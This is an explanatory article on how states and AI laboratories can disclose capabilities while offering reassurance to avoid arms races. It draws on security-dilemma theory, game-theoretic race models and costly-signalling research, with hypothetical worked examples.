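# Pairing capability disclosure with reassurance to avoid provoking an arms race

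## What does it mean to pair a show of strength with reassurance?

A state or company makes a *capability disclosure* when it deliberately reveals to a rival what it can do, for example by announcing a new weapon, testing or demonstrating it where others can watch, or sharing data about it. A rival that knows what it would face may decide not to attack. But it may also become alarmed and build the same thing as fast as it can, which leaves the disclosing state in the arms race it wanted to avoid.

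*Pairing* is an attempt to show strength without provoking an arms race. The state plans its disclosure of a capability together with *reassurance*, words or acts meant to convince a rival that the state will not use the capability to attack or coerce it. President Eisenhower tried versions of this in the 1950s with Atoms for Peace, an offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and Open Skies, a proposal for mutual aerial inspection. The problem has returned with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones), because the United States and China watch each other's progress and neither can be sure what the other would do with a large lead.

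A show of strength leads a rival to conclude both that the other state is strong and that the rival itself may be in danger. If the second conclusion matters more to the rival, an arms race is only one possible result. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, wrote that states that come to see another as hostile often build arms, change alliances, mobilize troops or strike first.

### The security dilemma

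Scholars call the underlying situation the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. The German navy was meant for use against Britain, but the Germans also knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable in every dispute with Britain. Few military capabilities are like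 bars on a window, which protect a house without threatening the neighbors.

The security dilemma can arise even when no state is aggressive or wrong about the other side. Jervis (2001) pointed out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a state certain of its rival's good intentions today must still consider that those intentions may change, and it cannot guarantee its own future conduct either. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes spirals of hostility that grow out of misperception from those in which a state arms itself knowing that this threatens others.

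Misperception does make things worse, because leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that everyone knows it. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only nations planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that founded NATO. Jervis's 1978 article explains that leaders who believe an innocent rival has nothing to fear will conclude that a rival that objects must be guilty, and will treat its arming as evidence against it. A government that thinks this way will see little point in reassuring anybody when it discloses a capability. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Jervis remarked that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing how its adversaries see the world, but that statesmen rarely make the effort.

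### Two models of how wars start

Whether a show of strength is wise depends on which mistake one fears more. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described two models. In the *deterrence model*, inspired by the Second World War, the danger is that an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight. Firmness prevents this error, while offers of compromise encourage it because the aggressor reads them as weakness. In the *spiral model*, drawn from the First World War, two states with reconcilable differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, which confirm the other's fears. Jervis cautioned that the models fit these wars only loosely. He believed that Britain, France and Germany would have fought even if they had read one another correctly in the 1930s.

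The deterrence model and the spiral model imply opposite policies for a state with a new capability. Under the deterrence model, the state should display its strength and avoid softening the message, but under the spiral model, the display itself provokes the rival. Jervis thinks disputes over the two models are mostly about the rival's intentions, which may remain uncertain even after the archives open. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when it is strong enough to believe that its threats extracted them, and when the thing conceded adds to its power. The last condition is a reason to worry about reassuring a rival by sharing technology with it. The handout adds that conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not think of itself as one.

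Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if a state guessed wrong about the other side's intentions. He thought a state should combine firmness and a visible willingness to fight with promises and a credible readiness to consider the other side's interests, but added that neither policymakers nor academics had worked out how to do this. Pairing is one attempt, and it carries the risks of both firmness and reassurance. In the 1930s, British leaders with the lessons of 1914 in mind treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo. Even sincere reassurance can do little in what Jervis later called a "deep" security dilemma, where both states would settle for safety but technology, shifting power or their own demanding standards of security make it unattainable.

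Another obstacle is that a show of strength gets more attention than the reassurance paired with it. People notice crises and new weapons, but cooperative acts are less dramatic and can go unnoticed. American officials inferred little from the Soviet Union's signing of the Austrian State Treaty in 1955, and its withdrawal of troops from Finland after the war also made little impression. States also often see a threatening motive in behaviour that an outsider would call at least partly cooperative, as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did with Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Planners should therefore expect a rival to take full notice of the disclosure and discount the reassurance.

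### Why a threat needs an assurance

The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat does not work without reassurance. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), he started from the idea that a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes the unspoken assurance that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. The same holds between states. An enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner.

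Assurances are easier to believe with deterrence than with what Schelling named *compellence*, the use of threats to make a rival do something. Each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms the assurance behind a deterrent threat. With a compellent threat ("move back a mile"), the rival has to trust that no demand for a second mile will follow. A newly disclosed capability can make deterrence hard to distinguish from compellence. Its owner may intend only to deter, but the rival has not yet seen the owner show restraint with it and may wonder what demands will come next.

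Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more credible and its promises of restraint less so. They tested this in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about a hypothetical dispute with China in which China's relative power and past record of restraint varied. Greater Chinese power had both effects, and respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they found both its threats and its assurances credible. The result is only suggestive, because survey respondents may not react as a government in a crisis would. But it fits the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War, which the paper cites. In his account, the American advance across the 38th parallel in 1950 persuaded Mao that war with the United States was inevitable, and he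 then dismissed American promises of restraint. Disclosing a capability reveals greater power, so by this reasoning it makes the accompanying promise harder to believe when the rival most needs to believe it.

### Disclosure, reassurance and restraint

Schelling's assurance is a conditional promise that the other side will not be harmed if it complies. Reassurance in the broader sense concerns intentions and may involve no demand. Jeffrey Knopf's definition of security assurances, which Bowen and Lentini quote in their work on nuclear nonproliferation, covers attempts to convince another state that the sender will not harm its security, or will not let others do so.

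*Restraint* means giving up, limiting or delaying a use or development of a capability that a state could otherwise pursue. A state can reassure without restraint, for instance by giving a speech about its peaceful aims, and it can practise restraint without reassuring anyone if no rival notices. Restraint reassures when the rival can see it and a state with hostile plans would have had to give up too much to imitate it.

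The Franck Report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was an early proposal that combined disclosure, restraint and reassurance. A committee of Chicago scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, wrote it in June 1945 to advise the government on how to reveal the weapon to the world. They suggested disclosing the bomb through a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States would then point to its restraint in having the weapon but not using it. It would reassure other nations by offering to renounce future use and to join them in supervising the weapon. The scientists did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American opinion approved. Without an effective agreement, they expected the nuclear arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning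 after the demonstration.

How a show of strength and reassurance fit together matters as much as having both. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the choice includes how and through which channel to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it, and that several signals sent at once may reinforce or contradict one another. A conciliatory speech by a head of government would be much less reassuring if the company that built the system boasted of dominance the same week.

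### Why disclose at all?

A state that keeps its capabilities secret avoids alarming its rivals, at least for a while. The most familiar reason to disclose them is deterrence, since a secret weapon deters no one. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recall the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks, but doesn't tell other countries about it. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, described the policy as "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". Concealment is necessary for some capabilities because they stop working once a rival knows enough to counter them.

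Another motive for disclosure is bargaining. A rival will not make concessions because of a weapon it does not know about. Disclosure may also change what the rival spends its money on. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats deliberate revelation as a tool of long peacetime competition, and its cases include American bombers and stealth aircraft.

Sometimes the purpose is to warn of a danger that both sides share. When the physicist Arthur Compton forwarded the Franck Report, he objected, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, that if the United States did not use the bomb in the current war the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. A scientific panel advising the government took up the diplomatic side that same month. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) its members recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about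 the progress on atomic weapons before using them, and inviting ideas for cooperation. (They saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.)

A similar argument about AI appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on the race towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states do not know what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, since it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. One can accept Kreps's case for openness without her case for speed. Karl Mueller's paper gives a reason for openness, which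 is that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and the mere fear that the rival is about to gain a disarming advantage could provoke an attack.

Finally, a state may want to disclose a capability before it leaks. Franck and colleagues thought secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics and could work out the rest. A government that expects discovery can choose when to disclose and attach a reassurance, which a spy's report would lack. But they also saw a case for waiting if no agreement was in reach, so that other nations would enter the race reluctantly, on guesswork and without proof that the bomb worked.

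### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a rival races when the harm it expects from not racing is greater than the cost of racing, which is 6 throughout. The expected harm is the chance the rival assigns to hostile use of the other state's capability, multiplied by the damage such use would do.

| Stage | Chance of hostile use | Damage if it happens | Expected harm | Rival's choice |
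| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before disclosure | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Holds back |
| Disclosure alone | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | Races |
| Disclosure with reassurance | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | Holds back |

The disclosure doubles the damage the rival thinks it could suffer but doesn't change its suspicion, so the expected harm rises from 5 to 10 and the rival enters an arms race. Reassurance that halves the suspicion brings the expected harm back to 5.

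A weaker reassurance might not stop the rival from racing. With damage at 20, the rival holds back only if it puts the chance of hostile use at 0.3 or below (6 divided by 20). Lowering that estimate from 0.5 to 0.35 increases trust, but the expected harm is still 7, so the rival still races. If a clumsy disclosure raised suspicion to 0.7, the reassurance has to cut it by more than half. Restraint can also prevent a race by lowering the damage instead of the suspicion. A state that verifiably gave up enough of the capability to bring the damage down to 12 would stop the race even if suspicion stayed at 0.5.

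Deterrence is calculated the same way. Jervis described the expected punishment that deters an attacker as its perceived severity combined with its perceived probability. The disclosing state therefore wants the rival to think that punishment is likely if the rival attacks and that harm is unlikely if it doesn't. Only the second probability appears in the table, and Schelling's assurance keeps the two separate.

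The example leaves out the rival's hope of catching up and assumes that racing would remove the whole danger. If the rival expected racing to remove only half of the danger, it would gain 5 at a cost of 6 after the disclosure, and would stay out even without reassurance. But a rival that hoped to overtake might race for the prize even if it had no suspicions.

The model also leaves out domestic politics. Its cost of 6 assumes a single calculating actor, but ministries and arms firms may want the programme for their own reasons, which lowers the cost of racing for the leaders who decide. Pressing domestic needs can raise that cost.

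The example also assumes that the rival believes the disclosure. States often disbelieve a bare claim, as the American general does in *Dr. Strangelove* when he hears of the doomsday machine. But a rival can doubt the claim and still race. Suppose it thinks the damage is 20 if the claim is true and 10 if it is a bluff, and keeps its suspicion at 0.5. It will then race if it thinks the claim has more than a one in five chance of being true, which may be far too little belief to deter it from anything.

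## When does revealing a capability make a rival speed up?

Game theorists have studied this question with models of technology races, in which competitors give up safety to gain speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

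A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own; one third if each knows only its own; and five twelfths if both teams' capabilities are public. They called this increase in danger the "curse of too much information".

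With private information, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak. With public information, two teams close in capability will take risks however strong they are. Two close teams are more common than two weak ones, and the difference grows as capability matters more. If µ, the importance of capability, doubles from 2 to 4, the risk drops from 1/3 to 1/12 under private information, but only from 5/12 to 11/48 (about 0.23) under public information.

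Even in this early model, publicity can lower the risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 5/9 under private information and 5/12 under public information. The model assumes that the highest score always wins, which excludes luck in research.

### Close rivals and distant rivals

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a model of a race between two states. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety, but performing better only improves its odds of winning, by an amount that depends on *decisiveness*, m. A state that performs 0.2 better than its rival wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

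Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which research will pay off, and it rises as the remaining steps become clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It spent heavily on the project and later carried out the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

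What a state knows changes how it trades safety for speed:

- If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. Neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it, so they cut few.
- If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. The danger comes from weak states that cut corners to beat a rival they cannot see.
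- If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Disclosure therefore makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In their simulations with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so close rivals that can see each other soon stop doing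 so. By this reasoning, disclosure between close AI rivals becomes more dangerous as governments grow more confident that extra effort will reliably produce better systems.

The historical cases fit the model unevenly. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits well. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but the launch made him push the delayed American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa fits less well, because it built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

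The missile race of the same period is harder to explain. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. But a laggard that knows it is far behind is supposed to ease off, and the Americans raced even though they thought the gap was large. Most of their build-up came after they discovered that they were ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviets had only 4, and over 1,000 by 1965.

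The model fits the missile race poorly partly because it holds each state's budget fixed. Racing harder in the model means taking more risks with safety, while in the missile race it also meant spending more. The model also takes as given what each side knows, so no state in it decides whether to disclose anything.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but risked losing them the prize. The results did not support either of the two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely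 to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of position was significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people act when they are too far behind to catch up, because even if one player always chose unsafe development and the other never did, the gap after five rounds would be only two and a half steps.

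### A safety warning that gives away progress

Developers sometimes have good reason to reveal a capability so that others can protect themselves from it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verifiable evidence of such a hazard. In Ding's model, the warning does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is, but a rival can infer progress from it because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

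In the model, laboratory A tests its AI and finds evidence of a hazard with probability p. A may also have reached a milestone that puts it ahead of its rival, laboratory B, though B could still catch up. The probability that A has reached this milestone is q if it has found evidence of a hazard, and a lower q0 if it has not. If A has evidence, it can publish a warning or keep quiet, but it cannot fake evidence. After a warning, defenders take precautions, and B decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or accelerate, for example by bringing forward a training run.

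Accelerating is worth v_H to B if A is advanced and a smaller v_L if it is not, since B gains more by moving early when it is about to lose a market it could still win. It costs B an amount c, plus a further h once B knows that the hazard is real and that rushing is riskier than it thought. After a warning, B therefore finds it worthwhile to accelerate only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least

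u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

A gets a benefit b from warning, which is the value of the precautions plus any reward for reporting. Reporting also takes work, such as arranging independent checks and removing sensitive details, and this burden varies from case to case between 0 and C. When B accelerates, A loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to protect. Advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet more often when they expect B to accelerate in response, and B accounts for this when interpreting a warning.

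This example uses hypothetical numbers, not Ding's: v_L = 0, v_H = 1, c = 0.3, h = 0.1, p = 0.25, q0 = 0.2, q = 0.6, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and C = 5. These give a threshold u of 0.4. Before any news, B puts the chance that A is advanced at 0.3, which is below the threshold, so B keeps to its schedule.

Suppose that b is 1.4. If B never accelerated after a warning, advanced laboratories would warn as often as others. B would then put the chance that A is advanced at 0.6 after a warning, which is above the threshold, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated after a warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.4, so no advanced laboratory would warn. Every warning would come from a laboratory without a lead, so B would have no reason to accelerate.

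The stable outcome is in between. B accelerates just often enough to keep the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories at 40%, where B is indifferent between its two options. Ding proves that this happens when B accelerates after a warning with probability b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

With these numbers, b† is 2.8, so B accelerates after half of all warnings. B would always accelerate if b reached b†. It would never accelerate if q were no higher than u, because a dangerous finding would then be too weak a sign of progress to outweigh the confirmed hazard.

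The probability can also stand for A's uncertainty about how costly it is for B to accelerate, so the model doesn't require a laboratory to make this decision by chance. Ding works out a version in which these costs vary, and most of the results still hold.

### Paying for warnings and keeping them confidential

Suppose a government pays for warnings to get more of them, which raises b from 1.4 to 2.1. The table gives the results for laboratories that have found a hazard. Its last column adds a confidential channel, which B cannot observe, for reporting to the defenders. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth only 1.7 to the laboratory.

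| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 | b = 2.1 with a confidential channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced laboratories that warn publicly | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| Advanced laboratories that warn confidentially | – | – | 17% |
| Other laboratories that warn publicly | 18% | 27% | 38% |
| B's belief after a public warning that A is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that B accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 20% |

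The payment produces half as many warnings again, but it also raises the chance of pursuit after each one from 50% to 75%. B's belief that the sender is advanced stays at 0.4. The higher payment tempts more advanced laboratories to warn, which would push that belief up, but B responds by accelerating more often until enough of them keep quiet again. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, and whether they came from the same mix of laboratories as before, would miss the faster race. (If B's costs vary, the belief rises somewhat, though by less than it would if B's behaviour stayed the same.)

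More warnings do not necessarily make people safer. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders take precautions, while an acceleration raises it by 4 points. If the same figures hold here, warnings reduce risk only if B accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. At b = 2.1, B accelerates after exactly 75%, so the payment has cancelled the safety benefit of the warnings.

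Ding also proves that a laboratory's voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident on average when it gets no outside reward for them. An accident would hurt the laboratory too, so it would not warn people if it expected its rival to speed up enough to cancel the benefit. The proof assumes that the laboratory judges the risks correctly and gains nothing else from warning people, such as publicity. If the laboratory would bear little of the harm, it would warn too rarely without a subsidy, so a small one can still reduce risk.

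The confidential channel works much better than the payment. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.4 but avoids the chance of losing 2 to a rival that accelerates, so it prefers this channel whenever the chance of pursuit is above 20%. If pursuit were more likely than 20%, every advanced laboratory would stop warning in public, and B would have nobody to pursue. The chance of pursuit therefore settles at 20%, and more laboratories of both kinds report what they have found.

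But B never learns of Ding's confidential reports, so they cannot help a state that wants to deter a rival by disclosing a capability. Requiring every laboratory with evidence to issue a public warning would not help either, because B could no longer assume that the most advanced ones were keeping quiet. B would then put the chance that A is advanced at 0.6 and accelerate every time.

### Leads that a rival cannot contest

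All of this depends on B having a chance to catch up. Ding notes that if B could not catch A, accelerating would be worth less to B when A is advanced than when it is not, so news of A's progress would discourage B. Suppose accelerating is worth 0.5 to B if A has no real lead and 0.1 if B cannot catch A, and B accelerates only if the expected value is above 0.3. If B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it cannot catch A, the expected value is 0.42 and B accelerates. If news of A's progress raises that chance to 0.6, the expected value falls to 0.26 and B keeps to its schedule.

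In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) modeled two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it works less hard if it has made none itself and harder if it has already made one. A firm that reveals a breakthrough without knowing its rival's progress therefore risks speeding the rival up. Kocourek's calculations suggest that firms should reveal a breakthrough immediately if research is so difficult that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, and never if research is easy. In *Strategic disclosure of intermediate research results*, Gill (2008) showed that a leader may also disclose its results to prove that it is committed to a project, in the hope that the rival will quit.

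Evidence from the drug industry is consistent with this. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Zhang (2024) used clinical trial data to study how firms respond when a competitor reveals that it has started an early-phase trial. Firms invested less in the same area of medicine if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. These were real decisions involving large sums, but the comparison with an arms race is imperfect because a drug company that gives up on one disease can turn to another.

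AI companies also respond to news of progress. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics had been solved. On 1 September the company set a new internal model to work on the problems whose prizes it thought were still available, and a week later it announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One would expect this response from a company that thinks it can still win something, but this is only one episode, and the rumours concerned solved problems rather than a hazard.

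### When the rivals are states

Ding's laboratories are companies competing for a market, so one that falls hopelessly behind can drop out and sell something else. A state can't drop out in the same way, because a rival with an unassailable lead might coerce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that enmity in a race can come from an existing rivalry or from the damage that losing would do to a state's security. They also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Proof of a commanding lead might therefore persuade a drug company to give up, but it could make a frightened government take greater risks.

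The wish to deter an attack can also change who discloses. In Ding's model, advanced laboratories are the most inclined to keep quiet, so B discounts what a warning tells it about progress. But if deterrence makes advanced states at least as willing to disclose as others, B has no reason to discount the disclosure. In the numerical example, B would then put the chance that the sender is advanced at 0.6 or more and always accelerate.

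A fearful state may speed up without a disclosure. In the example, B only narrowly prefers to keep to its schedule when it has no news. If fear of coercion raised the value of catching up with an advanced rival from 1 to 1.1, B would accelerate even without news. Silence would then not prevent the race, and a state that relied on it would lose the chance to offer reassurance.

Secrecy can also make restraint harder to maintain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capabilities get too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At moderate levels of risk, it can be stable for both to race or for both to slow down. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, so racing while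 the other holds back becomes more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a government that fears a hidden sprint would need to see more of its rival's progress before slowing down. But the same openness could start a sprint between two close rivals with no agreement.

Reassurance can reduce racing without hiding any strength, but it has to address the rival's reason for racing. In the earlier example with b at 2.1 and no confidential channel, B accelerates after 75% of warnings. If B is a state, the 1 it would gain by catching up with an advanced rival might consist of 0.7 in commercial benefit and 0.3 in protection against coercion. A fully believed promise never to coerce B would then remove the 0.3, and the chance that B accelerates after a warning would fall from 75% to 21%. This would happen even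 though B would be more confident that the sender was advanced (0.57 instead of 0.4), since advanced senders would have less to fear from giving a warning.

If 0.9 of the value were commercial and only 0.1 came from fear, the same promise would reduce pursuit only to 67%. B would respond better to an offer that reduced the harm of losing the market, such as guaranteed access to the other country's AI systems. If B were racing because it underestimated the danger, the best reassurance might be evidence about the hazard. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.3 would lift the threshold u to 0.6 and end pursuit. Technical help could have the opposite effect if it made catching up easier, since a lower c also lowers the threshold.

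A promise also reduces B's fear only as far as B believes it. If fear accounts for 0.3 of the value and B believes only half of the promise, 0.15 remains, and B still accelerates after 61% of warnings.

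## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A rival doubts a promise of restraint because a hostile state would make the same promise. Political scientists call such a statement *cheap talk* because benign and hostile states can make it equally easily. A *costly signal* is an act whose drawbacks a state with the claimed intentions is more willing to accept than a state without them, so it gives the rival some evidence of those intentions.

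The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The signal must be risky enough that a hostile state won't send it, but not so risky that a benign state won't either.

Suppose a state gains 5 if its rival stands down, whatever the state's *type* (its private intentions, here benign or hostile). If either type loses 4 by making a reassuring gesture, it still comes out ahead by 1. Both types therefore make the gesture and the rival learns nothing from it, which is called a *pooling* outcome.

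Now suppose the state can accept a limit on how it uses its new capability. The limit lowers a benign state's payoff by only 2, because it had little interest in the forbidden uses, but lowers a hostile state's payoff by 8, because it was counting on them. The benign type gains 3 overall and accepts, while the hostile type would lose 3 and refuses. The two types reveal themselves by acting differently, which makes this a *separating* outcome.

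Credibility depends on how much the cost differs between the types, so a large expense may prove nothing. Raising the flat cost from 4 to 6 would stop both types from paying it. A high flat cost could even mislead the rival, because a hostile state may have more to gain when others lower their guard. If the hostile type gained 8 instead of 5, only hostile states would pay the 6.

Separation is rarely complete, since some hostile states are patient or find the limit easy to live with. Suppose every benign state accepts the limit and so does one hostile state in three. A rival whose suspicion starts at 0.5 then calculates the chance that a state that accepted is hostile as

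(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.25.

In the first worked example, the rival held back from racing if its suspicion was 0.3 or below, so this signal would be enough. But a rival whose suspicion started at 0.7 would lower it only to about 0.44 and would still race. To bring that suspicion down to 0.3, the limit would have to deter more than four in five hostile states. Once every benign state is expected to accept the limit, refusing it also becomes strong evidence of hostility, so a benign government that cannot get the limit through its legislature would look hostile.

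### How much should the first step risk?

Restraint can be dangerous for benign states too. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the objection of offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another. They argue that even a benign state won't dare to show restraint if it is frightened, and that hostile states will fake restraint when it is safe, until a better opportunity comes along.

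Kydd replies that the two sides can start with something small. In the model, two states each choose twice whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. In the second round, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake. Trust, t, is the probability that the other state is benign.

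Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't. A hostile state that cooperated to appear benign would lose α, whichever type it faced. With probability t, its rival would be benign, and it could gain 2 by exploiting that rival in the second round. Faking is therefore not worthwhile if α is at least 2t.

A benign state that cooperates gains α now and 2 later if the other is benign, and loses α if the other is hostile. It takes this risk if t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α. When trust is below one half, the first-round stakes that separate the types therefore satisfy

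2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

If t is 1/3, the first round can matter between two thirds and 2 times as much as the second. If t is 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much. Kydd concluded that states that truly want security can always find suitable signals, however little they trust each other at first. This holds in the model, but a very distrustful pair would have to judge the size of the first step almost exactly.

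Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. The computer paired them at random and gave each a benign or hostile set of cash payoffs. Participants knew the chance that their partner was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). First-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round.

As predicted, a cooperative first move was a more reliable sign of a benign player when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also became more trusting when a partner had risked more. Cooperation between benign players was most common at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory implies.

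But pairs of benign players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Taking all levels of trust together, they cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at best. With high initial trust, the highest rate was 54%, compared with the 100% the model predicted. With low trust, they failed to cooperate in 60–80% of cases even at intermediate stakes.

Some players seem to have assumed the worst without good reason. When trust was high and first-round stakes were 0.6, benign players earned an average of $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by defecting. In conditions where cooperation made sense, benign players who defected anyway guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. A state planning a disclosure should allow for the possibility that a rival leader thinks like these defectors and will discount even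 a well-designed signal.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when a state pays and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

- *Tying hands* means arranging to pay a price later only if one breaks one's word. CSET's examples include public statements of AI policy and votes in international bodies, which would make a reversal embarrassing.
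- *Sunk costs* are costs that a state pays at the start and cannot recover, whatever it does next. CSET mentions licensing requirements for AI algorithms and large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due in the future whether or not the state keeps its promise. Examples are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
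- *Reducible costs* are costs that a state pays at the start but can offset by doing what it said it would. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand better.

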